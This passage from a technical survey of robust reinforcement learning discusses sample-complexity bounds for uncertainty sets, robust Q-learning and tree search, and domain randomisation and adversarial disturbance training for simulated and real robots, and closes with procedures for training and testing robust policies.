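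A chi-square ball has the opposite effect, because it amplifies errors about rare events. Nature can raise a small probability $p$ by about $\sqrt{\rho p}$. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and fails for good with a nominal probability of 0.0001. With a radius of 1, nature can raise this to about 0.01. The learner sees one failure on average in 10,000 observations, but could easily see none or two. For zero, one and two failures, the estimated nominal values are 100, 99.0 and 98.1, while the estimated robust values are 100, 50.0 and 41.3. A robust learner therefore needs an accurate estimate of a failure probability that an ordinary learner can ignore.

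KL balls also depend on rare events, and here the theory was less complete. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The best earlier upper bound was $SA/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. It stayed this high however small the radius, although the problem becomes ordinary learning as the radius goes to zero. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give a bound for radii below 1 that corrects this:

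$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\min\Big\{e^{\rho/p_{\min}},\,\frac{\sqrt\rho}{p_{\min}},\,\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The factor in brackets reflects the extra samples needed for robustness. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.044, it is about 43, while the earlier bound implied a factor of 10,000.

Wang and colleagues also extend the lower bounds from some radii to all radii. The upper and lower bounds now differ by at most a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or $(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$, whichever is larger. For radii of at least $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, the bounds match, and the learner needs about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, whatever accuracy is required. At these radii nature can put all the probability on any possible next state, so the learner only needs to find out which next states are possible.

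These results all use discounted returns. For a system that runs indefinitely, the designer may care more about the average reward per step. Earlier sample bounds for this objective assumed that the process keeps mixing under every policy, for example that every policy eventually visits every state. An operator who can leave a machine on or off forever violates that assumption. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, require only weak communication, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. To learn a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust average, they need about

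$$\frac{SA\,\mathrm{Span}(u)^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. $\mathrm{Span}(u)$ is the difference in long-run total reward, relative to the average, between starting in the best state and starting in the worst. The bound also covers s-rectangular sets, which had no such result before. Their algorithm solves a discounted problem with a discount factor close to 1.

For KL balls, the radius must be small enough that nature cannot remove a transition. For total variation, any positive radius works, even without weak communication, but the resulting objective may be useless. If a broken machine stays broken and earns nothing, nature can eventually break it under any policy, so every policy has a robust average reward of zero.

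### Fixed datasets and robust Q-learning

With a fixed dataset, the learner can use the same estimate-and-plan method, but it cannot choose where to sample. Shi and colleagues cover the case where every state-action pair appears in the data. Their sufficient sample sizes still hold with $1/\mu_{\min}$ in place of $SA$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest pair's share of the observations. For 100 pairs, the rarest of which makes up 0.1% of the data, the sufficient sample size is ten times as large as with even coverage.

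This condition is hard to meet in robust learning because the worst model may often lead to states that were rare when the data were collected. A careful operator's records contain few examples of what to do in those states. If a state-action pair is missing from the data, the guarantee does not apply.

To cover both sampling error and model mismatch under total variation, the planner can add the two radii. With a mismatch of 0.1 and the earlier statistical radius of 0.06 for five next states and 1,000 observations, a radius of 0.16 covers both for that pair.

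Storing the estimated model can take $S^2A$ numbers. Q-learning stores only one number per state-action pair and can process the data one step at a time. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, made it robust by using a contamination set with contaminated share $\rho$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, earning $r$ and reaching $s'$, the learner updates

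$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s')+\gamma\rho\min_xV(x)\Big],$$

where $V(x)=\max_bQ(x,b)$ is the current value of state $x$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the reward is 1, the next state is worth 50 and the worst state 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\rho=0.1$, the term in brackets is 45.6, compared with 50.5 in ordinary Q-learning.

The update is unbiased because the worst case under contamination is linear in the nominal probabilities. In the machine example with a broken state worth 0, the updates average 44.1, exactly the worst case for that set. A total variation ball with the same radius contains the contamination set and gives 44. (Wang and Zou call the total variation set less conservative, but the inclusion, which they also state, implies the opposite.)

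They prove that the estimates converge to the optimal robust values if every pair keeps occurring. The number of steps needed for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest pair, and the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps until the process's current state barely depends on its starting state. The bound matched the one for ordinary Q-learning that the paper used for comparison.

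In their first experiments, Wang and Zou trained agents in environments with random jumps and tested them without the jumps. One task was Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning overall, and its advantage grew with the mismatch between training and testing. The contamination guarantee does not explain the Frozen Lake result, because every model in the set keeps at least a share $1-\rho$ of the random jumps, so the test environment lies outside the set. The theory better fits a further test in which a taxi was sometimes moved to the worst state. In that test, robust Q-learning earned more reward, with less variation, than a method that trains the agent against a learned adversary.

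*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) extends Q-learning to total variation balls. To imitate the worst case, the algorithm sometimes replaces an observed next state whose value is above a threshold with a fixed bad state. In the machine example with radius 0.1, it would have to replace one in nine of the observations worth 50 with the broken state. The average is then $0.8\times50+0.1\times40=44$, which matches the worst case. Because the replacement rule depends on value estimates, the algorithm uses estimates from an earlier stage to keep the rule separate from the current estimates.

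The main term of their bound, as revised in 2026, is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

and the mixing term is the same as before. This is never more than the best bound they cite for ordinary Q-learning. The previous explicit bound for robust Q-learning from one trajectory, for chi-square sets, contained $1/\mu_{\min}^9$. If the rarest pair takes up 0.1% of the steps, that factor alone is $10^{27}$, compared with 1,000 in the new bound. Jiao and Li remain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ above the best possible rate for total variation, and they believe that Q-learning cannot avoid this.

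### Why live interaction can fail

An agent that learns by acting in the nominal environment observes only the states it reaches there, but worst-case transitions may lead to other states. Suppose a machine's next state is always worth 50 in the nominal environment. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case transition can instead lead, with probability 0.1, to an overheated state that never occurs in the nominal environment. There, one button leads to a recovery worth 10 and the other to a breakdown worth 0. The worst-case expected next value is $0.9\times50+0.1\times10=46$ if the agent presses the right button and 45 if it presses the wrong one. More steps in the nominal environment provide no evidence about which button is right. With a simulator, the agent could start in the overheated state and try both.

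The same problem can arise when the state is reachable but very hard to find, as in the earlier example, where the agent must press one exact sequence of 20 buttons to reach it. Nature can move the agent there in a single step.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) shows that efficient learning is impossible in general for this reason, and proposes an assumption for total variation sets that makes it possible. The lowest optimal robust value of any state must be zero. A machine that can break down permanently and then earns nothing satisfies this. Nature's worst move is then to send probability to a state worth zero, and the agent can calculate the loss without ever visiting that state. The worst case becomes

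$$\min_{p\in\mathcal U}\sum_ip_iV_i=(1-\rho)\min_q\Big\{\sum_iq_iV_i:\;0\le q_i\le\frac{\hat p_i}{1-\rho},\;\sum_iq_i=1\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is a robust problem with a smaller discount factor, in which nature can only reweight transitions that the nominal environment produces. It is also $1-\rho$ times the conditional value at risk at level $1-\rho$. In the machine example it gives 44, as before. The assumption fails if the machine can always be repaired. The designer could subtract a constant from the rewards to make the lowest value zero, but would first need to know the lowest value, which may belong to a state that the agent never sees.

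KL and chi-square balls exclude, by definition, transitions that are impossible under the nominal model, so they avoid the most severe form of the problem. But nature can still make rare states common, as in the machine failure example. Some earlier work therefore assumed a limit on how much more often the worst model visits any state than the nominal model does.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace this limit with a measure of how hard it is to detect errors in the value function. They also allow functions such as neural networks in place of a table. Learning proceeds in episodes of $H$ steps:

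1. Among the candidate value functions that remain, choose the one that predicts the highest robust return, and follow its policy for an episode.
2. Add the observed transitions to the data.
3. For each candidate, fit a second function that solves the inner minimisation for all state-action pairs at once.
4. Discard the candidates that violate the robust Bellman equation on the data by clearly more than the best fit does.

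The second function replaces a separate calculation for every state-action pair. For a KL ball, for example, it predicts the dual variable $\beta$ in the earlier formula. The main assumptions are that both families of functions are rich enough and that no model in the set allows new transitions. Under total variation, Ghosh and colleagues need an additional assumption to rule out new transitions.

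Regret here is the total shortfall in robust value over all episodes. After $K$ episodes it is at most about $\sqrt{dH^2B^2K}$, plus any error from approximating the inner minimisation. $B$ bounds the terms in the dual formula. The robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, $d$, is roughly the largest number of successive policies that can each reveal a substantial error that data from the earlier policies did not. The bound does not depend directly on the number of states, so it can be useful in large problems with a simple structure.

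The bound is weak even for a small tabular problem. For chi-square sets, the number of steps needed is about $H^5(1+\sqrt\rho)^2S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $H=10$ steps per episode, $S=10$ states, $A=5$ actions and a radius of $\rho=1$, that is a billion steps for an error of $\varepsilon=1$. The bound also leaves out computation, and finding the most optimistic remaining candidate among all neural networks of a given size may be infeasible.

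### Robust tree search

An agent with a simulator does not have to learn a policy for every state. It can plan from its current state by sampling possible futures, as Monte Carlo tree search does in board games. Dam and colleagues, whose treatment of uncertain rewards came up earlier, use worst-case values in this search. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Starting at the current state, choose the action with the highest estimated robust value plus a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often.
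2. Draw a reward and a next state from the nominal simulator, and continue until the search reaches a new state or the depth limit.
3. Estimate the value there by following a simple fixed policy.
4. On the way back, recompute each action's value with the robust Bellman update, using balls around the observed rewards and next-state frequencies.
5. Combine the action values in each state into a new state value.

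The last step uses a power mean:

$$\hat V(s)=\Big(\sum_a\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\hat Q(s,a)^k\Big)^{1/k}.$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search chose action $a$ there. With $k=1$ this is the ordinary average, and a larger $k$ gives more weight to the best actions. The proof of the convergence rate mentioned earlier does not show how the error depends on the number of states, the number of actions or the depth. The tree also contains no state that the simulator never produces, so the planner cannot estimate such a state's value by search.

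The theory covers uncertain rewards and transitions, but the experiments vary only the transitions. The experiments use a radius of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 random seeds. In Frozen Lake, the planner assumes one slip probability and acts under another. The table shows the success rates for an assumed slip probability of 0.3.

| Search method | True slip 0.1 | True slip 0.3 | True slip 0.5 |
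|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Chi-square | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

In the middle column, where there is no mismatch, the chi-square version succeeds more than three times as often as the ordinary one. A robust policy could hardly do that much better if the ordinary search had found the best policy for the nominal model. The ordinary search had probably not converged, so the table reflects a difference in search quality as well as robustness.

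In a second task, a gambler bets repeatedly to reach a target sum. Ordinary search that assumed a winning probability of at least 0.5 staked everything on one bet and did badly when the true odds were worse. The robust versions performed more consistently, which Dam and colleagues attribute to smaller bets. This explanation is doubtful when the odds are unfavourable, because a gambler who starts halfway to the target and wins each bet with probability 0.4 has a 40% chance of reaching it with a single all-or-nothing bet, but almost none with a long series of small ones.

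The third task was to decide when to exercise a financial option. The ordinary planner assumed a 50% chance of a price rise at each step, and its reward fell from about 5 to almost zero when the true chance was 80%. The robust planners earned steadier rewards across the range of true probabilities.

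## Training neural-network policies for changed dynamics

Robust value iteration stores a value for every state and minimises over next-state distributions for every state-action pair. Researchers often run tests on a simulated hopping robot with a 12-dimensional state. With only ten values per dimension, a table of its states would have a trillion entries. Designers therefore use a neural network as the policy and train it on simulated episodes.

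The inner minimisation is harder to carry over. A physics simulator produces one next state at a time instead of a distribution, and it is usually deterministic, so a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball around its prediction contains only that prediction. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, write that it is unclear how to obtain sets of transition probabilities for such problems, or how to extend the exact methods to neural networks. Physical errors such as extra weight also affect every state at once, so the natural uncertainty set is not rectangular.

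The methods below each approximate a different part of the calculation. Domain randomisation restricts nature to a few physical parameters and usually replaces the minimum over them with an average. Disturbance training searches for the minimum by trial and error. Robust actor-critic methods compute the minimum only at sampled states, using an approximate value function. Entropy regularisation does not model nature explicitly and relies on randomness in the policy. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2021, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

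### Domain randomisation and the worst sampled models

Domain randomisation samples new simulator parameters, such as mass and friction, before each episode. The training algorithm runs the policy on many samples and updates it to raise the average return. This maximises the weighted average from the section on less cautious objectives, with the sampling distribution as the weights. It does not guarantee good performance at the worst parameter values, so a policy with a high average return may still fail under a rare combination of parameters.

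Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train on the worst share of the draws instead, which approximates the conditional value at risk. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters and run one episode with each.
2. Keep the share $\epsilon$ of the episodes with the lowest returns.
3. Update the policy using only these episodes.

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the update uses 24 episodes. Learning was unstable when $\epsilon$ was small from the start, because the updates then included too few successful episodes for the policy to learn good behaviour. The experiment below therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 iterations and the fraction $\epsilon$ for the last 100. The task was to make the hopping robot move forward, with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.

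| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| All draws | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Worst 10% of draws | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Worst 5% of draws | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Randomising the parameters nearly doubled the mean return. Training on the worst 10% then doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. The 5th percentile rose much less, so a small part of the parameter range remained difficult. One reason may be that the algorithm runs a single episode per parameter draw, so the lowest returns come from unlucky starts as well as difficult parameters.

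Rajeswaran and colleagues also fixed the torso mass during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still handled a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when training also varied the mass. Randomising some parameters can therefore give partial protection against errors in others.

### Widening the ranges automatically

The designer still has to choose the ranges. Narrow ranges may miss the real error, and wide ranges slow down training if they apply from the start. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this choice at OpenAI. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand and adjusts the ranges during training:

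1. Pick one parameter and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the others at random from their own ranges.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough runs at that end, average the results. Widen the range there if the average is above an upper threshold, and narrow it if the average is below a lower one.
4. Between these tests, train the policy on ordinary draws from the current ranges.

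They first compared automatic ranges with hand-chosen ones on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. Both policies trained for about 14 days with the same settings apart from the ranges. The highest possible score was 50 successes in a row. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 and the one with automatic ranges 40.5. Despite these similar scores, the policy with automatic ranges did about five times as well on the real hand, averaging 13.3 against 2.7 over ten trials each.

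On the Rubik's cube, two weeks of training gave an average of 1.8 successful moves with hand-chosen ranges and 3.8 with automatic ones. The best policy, which trained for months on a larger scale, averaged 26.8. In two of ten trials, it completed all 43 moves needed for a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube. These results used a cube with built-in sensors for the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the scramble. The improvement cannot be attributed to the wider ranges alone, because the team also changed the network and the simulator during those months. The total training experience was about 13,000 simulated years.

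Hand-tuned ranges can also become outdated quickly. In the block task, a policy from the team's earlier work had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it again after changes to the hardware and simulation.

Automatic widening tests the policy with only one parameter at a time set to an end of its range. With 20 parameters, there are about a million combinations in which every parameter is at one end or the other, and the method will almost never test any particular one. Because the method averages the results, it can also widen a range while the policy still fails in some combinations.

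### Learned disturbance forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Suppose a simulated cart weighs 10 kg but the real one weighs 12 kg. A motor force of 100 N accelerates the real cart at 8.3 m/s² instead of 10. The simulated cart would move the same way if a 17 N force opposed the motor. A policy that can handle any push of up to 17 N can therefore handle this error in the mass.

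A second neural network, the adversary, learns which forces to apply at chosen points, such as the hopping robot's foot. Its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy against it.
2. Keep the robot's policy fixed and train the adversary to lower its return.

At an equilibrium of this game, the robot's policy would have the highest worst-case return against all forces within the limit. But alternating the two steps may never reach one. Suppose the robot must brace left or right before each push, and stays upright only if it braces towards the side the push comes from. Once it learns to brace left, the adversary switches to pushing from the right, the robot learns to brace right, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, the robot always braces to the same side, so a push from the other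 side always knocks it over. If it chose a side by tossing a coin instead, it would stay upright half the time against any adversary that cannot see the result.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. In tests without disturbances, the best policy trained with disturbances scored 5444 for a running robot, compared with 5093 for ordinary training. For a walking robot, the scores were 5854 and 5418. On hopping and swimming tasks, disturbance training scored about 1% lower, but it gave higher returns than ordinary training for most combinations of changed mass and friction.

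As in the tree-search results on Frozen Lake, the robust method outperformed the ordinary one even when the dynamics were unchanged, so the ordinary method had not found the best policy for the nominal dynamics. Some of the robust method's advantage under changed mass and friction may therefore come from better optimisation rather than robustness.

The limit on the adversary's force is hard to choose. A weak adversary gives little protection, and one that is too strong can prevent the robot from ever completing the task. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces made learning unstable. *LiRA* (2024) sets upper and lower limits in advance, centred on zero, because a one-sided disturbance would bias the original environment.

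The adversary may also learn faster than the robot, which *Taming the Adversary* (2026) identifies as a cause of overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper uses the ratio of the total cost to the total squared size of the disturbances as the objective. If a push of size 1 leads to a cost of 10 and a push of size 2 to a cost of 30, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5, so the adversary gains nothing from the larger push.

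Another approach is to train against a group of adversaries. In the bracing example, a group that contains both a left-pushing and a right-pushing adversary would stop the cycle. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tests each finished policy by training ten new adversaries against it. Policies trained with a single adversary coped reasonably well with random action noise, but policies trained with a group did better against the new adversaries. The method updates only the few adversaries in the group that hurt the policy most. Updating all of them produced a policy that did badly even against the most harmful adversary in its own group.

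### Perturbed actions

Tessler and colleagues let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the other, the system carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. For example, if motor commands run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, a command of 1 becomes 0.8 at worst. Occasional replacement resembles sudden pushes, while blending resembles a constant force such as extra weight.

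The takeover version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. It resembles contamination, except that the contaminated share must follow from an action the agent could have taken. It has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy, whereas the blended version may require a random one. To compute the takeover policy, Tessler and colleagues repeatedly find the best policy against the current adversary, then move the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step response. Each round multiplies the largest error in the value by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which is 0.95 for $\eta=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.9. The proof of this bound assumes exact calculations, so it does not apply to neural networks.

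Tessler and colleagues trained neural-network versions on several robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They report that both kinds of perturbation produced policies robust to sudden disturbances and changes in mass. Returns also improved in the absence of perturbations, which they attribute to a regularising effect.

An adversary that acts only through the agent's actions cannot represent every modelling error. In the earlier machine example, the fast and slow settings have nominal failure probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and the discount factor is 0.9. Even an adversary that chose every action could not reduce the value below 50.9, the value of always running slowly. The agent would therefore still run the machine fast whenever it could. But if the true failure probability of the fast setting is 0.20, that policy has a value of only 35.7. Perturbed actions are better suited to robots,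 where many modelling errors have effects similar to a change in motor force.

### Robust value updates in actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. To make the method robust, we can train the critic on the reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. Hafsi and colleagues explain that this is difficult for Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler balls because the worst-case transition usually has no explicit formula and may change whenever the policy changes. The usual formula for improving the actor therefore does not apply directly.

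For Wasserstein balls, they use a dual formula. With the distance $d$ between states, it is

$$\min_{p:\,W(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[V(x)]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat p}\Big[\min_y\big(V(y)+\lambda d(x,y)\big)\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of moving probability by one unit of distance. At a given price, nature moves each nominal next state $x$ to the state $y$ that minimises the sum of its value and the price of getting there. The expectation on the right uses only the nominal model, so the learner can estimate it from simulated transitions. This gives the following training loop:

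1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and record the transitions.
2. For each observed next state, search for a nearby state with a lower value.
3. Adjust the price to maximise the dual formula.
4. Train the critic on the resulting worst-case values.
5. Work out how changes in the policy would affect the value of the states nature has moved to, and update the actor accordingly.

For a fixed value of the dual variable, a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the dual expression. If the learner optimized the dual variable separately for each observation, the estimates would have the upward bias described in the last section.

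For problems with finitely many states and actions, Hafsi and colleagues derive exact formulas for the effect of a small change in the policy. One version of their method improves the robust value at every step and approaches a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might still be better. In their finite-state experiments, the learned policies closely matched those from exact robust dynamic programming. An older method by Wang and colleagues (2023) alternates between approximating the worst-case transitions and applying the ordinary policy update. It converges to a global optimum in discounted tabular problems.

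These guarantees do not carry over fully to neural networks. The search for a low-value state can just as easily find one that the critic undervalues as one that is dangerous, and it may select a position that the robot can't reach. The problem is worse for contamination sets, which use the lowest value of any state.

### Entropy regularisation

Maximum-entropy training adds a reward for randomness in the policy. With episodes of $T$ steps, the objective is

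$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Although this bonus cannot reproduce the worst case over a norm ball of transitions, it does protect against some other changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, work out which ones, for $\alpha=1$.

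For rewards, nature may replace $r$ with any $\tilde r$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The worst-case return over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective, up to a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, and $\varepsilon=\ln 2$, the smallest value for which the set contains the original rewards. With this value of $\varepsilon$, nature cannot lower both rewards at once. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time. In the worst case for this policy, nature lowers the better action's reward and raises the other's until both equal 1.62. Always taking the better action would guarantee only 1.31.

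For transitions, the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward. If the original reward is always positive, it is

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\ln r(s,a)+\mathcal H(s'|s,a).$$

The logarithm penalises very low rewards, and the entropy term favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy training on this reward maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return under the original one. With finitely many states and actions, the bound covers new transition probabilities $\tilde p$ that satisfy

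$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is $T$ times the average entropy of the next state and the action combined. A more random policy therefore allows larger changes. Nature can concentrate these changes in a few states or spread them over many.

Taken literally, the condition defining this set can exclude even the original environment. In an example with two actions, each leading to one of two next states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the left-hand side is $\ln4=1.39$ per step when the transitions do not change, but the limit is at most 1.02. The condition also excludes any change that makes a previously possible transition impossible. The theorem helps explain why randomness protects against some changes, but because of these exclusions it is not a practical guarantee for most robots.

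The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters searched for the shift of the hole that hurt performance most. With small shifts, the policies from ordinary and maximum-entropy training both succeeded almost every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and with larger shifts neither did. In another test, an arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the experimenters added an obstacle after training, a change the theorem does not cover. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned several routes and often got around it.

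In these experiments, policies were robust only when the entropy weight was large. Too large a weight makes the policy unnecessarily random and lowers the nominal return. The policy can limit this loss by being less random where mistakes would greatly reduce the return. In a navigation test, it followed a nearly fixed path past areas with high penalties and varied its route only after passing them.

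### Policies that identify the dynamics

As in the earlier three-state example, a policy with memory can learn which model it faces. It might infer a robot's weight from the first few movements and adjust, whereas a policy without memory has to work for every possible weight. The robot hand's policy did this with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Domain randomisation encourages this behaviour because the parameters stay the same throughout each episode.

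Akkaya and colleagues looked for evidence of such learning in 10,000 simulated trials of turning the cube over. The first turn took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When they erased the policy's internal state partway through, the turns slowed down and then sped up again, even though the physics had not changed. They also trained a separate network to predict the simulator's parameters from the internal state. At the start of an episode, its predictions were close to chance. Within ten seconds, it predicted whether the cube was larger than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60%. The task may not have required a precise estimate of the mass.

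A designer can estimate how much adaptation could help by training a specialist policy for each of several parameter settings and comparing the specialists with the best fixed policy. In the machine example, if the mild and severe models are equally likely, an operator who knew the model would run the machine fast in the mild case and slowly in the severe one, for an average value of 49.9. Always running slowly is worth 49.0, so identifying the model can add at most 0.9.

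Adaptation can also fail when the dynamics change suddenly. In simulation, the hand's policy became more likely to drop the cube after a joint broke during a trial. It gradually recovered, but never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. A policy with memory is not guaranteed to adapt when the real parameters lie outside the training ranges, either.

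The designer can instead adapt the ranges between episodes and retrain. Rajeswaran and colleagues sample parameter values, give more weight to those that better explain the observed movements, and fit a new distribution to the weighted samples. When the simulated target was far from the initial distribution, their method found a good policy after 11 episodes in the target environment, whereas training there from scratch would have taken more than 20,000. The method takes much more computation when many parameters are uncertain, because the number of samples needed grows quickly.

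### Comparing the methods

These experiments do not establish which method is best, because they use different baselines and perturbations. In the closest direct comparison, Eysenbach and Levine tested maximum-entropy training against both of Tessler's methods on robots with changed masses. Maximum-entropy training did at least as well when the entropy weight was large, but the test dates from 2021 and used only simulated robots. The robot-hand trials used real hardware but compared only different ways of choosing the randomization ranges.

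*Taming the Adversary* compares disturbance training with domain randomisation under both external forces and incorrect masses. Each method has an advantage on the perturbations it was trained on, so it matters that both kinds are tested. Until there are similar comparisons on real robots, the likely source of error is a better basis for choosing a method than the published scores. Domain randomisation suits uncertain parameters that the simulator already contains, while disturbance training suits forces that it leaves out. The two can be combined, as they were when the hand was trained with both randomised parameters and disturbances from random neural networks.

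### A training procedure

1. **Choose the parameters.** List the quantities that could differ on the real system, including delays and sensor errors. Vary each one in the simulator and keep those that noticeably change the return. Use measurements or manufacturing tolerances to set the range that the final policy has to cover.
2. **Train a nominal policy.** Start from the calibrated simulator and record the return. Decide in advance how much of this return you are willing to give up for robustness.
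3. **Widen the ranges gradually.** Increase a range when the policy does well at its ends, and stop at the required limit. If there may be forces that the simulator leaves out, add a weak adversary and strengthen it slowly.
4. **Find the worst region.** Test several hundred random combinations, with several episodes for each to average out bad luck. A sample of 300 has a 5% chance of missing a region that makes up 1% of the range. Then search more closely around the worst results, and test combinations of extreme values for the most important parameters.
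5. **Decide what to do about it.** Train a specialist on the worst region. If the specialist succeeds, give the region more weight in training, or add memory if the fixed policy cannot handle it without doing worse elsewhere. If even the specialist fails, the task may be impossible there. Remove the region only if measurements rule it out, and otherwise restrict where the robot may operate.
6. **Check the ranges on the real system.** Run a few cautious trials and compare the observed movements with the simulated ones. If no parameter values in the ranges reproduce them, widen the ranges or add the missing effect to the simulator. If only a small part of the ranges fits, narrow them and retrain.
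7. **Stop when the policy meets the requirements.** It should reach the minimum acceptable return throughout the required ranges and against a newly trained adversary, without losing more nominal return than the limit set in step 2.

If the policy does well in simulation but fails on the real robot, the ranges probably don't cover the real error, and more training on the same ranges is unlikely to help. If returns swing during disturbance training, reducing the force limit, updating the adversary less often or keeping several adversaries may stabilise them. If the nominal return falls too far, the designer should first check whether longer training restores it. If it doesn't, the designer can narrow the ranges, use a larger share of the draws in each update, lower the entropy weight or use a policy with memory.

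## Testing whether a policy is robust

The training procedure in the last section uses tests to decide when to widen a range and when to stop. Because these tests influence the policy, their results tend to overstate how well it performs, much as the catalogue firm's estimates were too high on the data used to choose its policy. Showing that the finished policy is robust requires a separate test.

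### A test procedure

1. Before training, write down the perturbations, their ranges and the lowest acceptable return. Use measurements from the real system where they exist.
2. Set some perturbations aside. These should include values beyond the training ranges and at least one kind of change that training never includes, such as a delay if training varies only masses.
3. Train the policy, choose the final version without looking at the perturbations set aside, and freeze it.
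4. Sweep each parameter across its test range while the others stay at their nominal values.
5. Vary the parameters jointly, using random combinations and the extreme values of those that mattered most in the sweeps.
6. Search for the worst combination, starting from the lowest returns so far, and rerun it with new episodes.
7. Report the nominal return, the worst return and the whole curve of return against the size of each perturbation, for every training run.

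A test within the training ranges measures how well training worked, but the real system may lie outside those ranges. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one method on simulated walking robots whose gravity, body shape and motor strength varied by up to 10%, then tested it with changes of up to 40%. Across all their main tasks, 14 robust methods outscored six ordinary ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four test levels, but by only 5.1 at the harshest. On this scale, 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or another strong reference.

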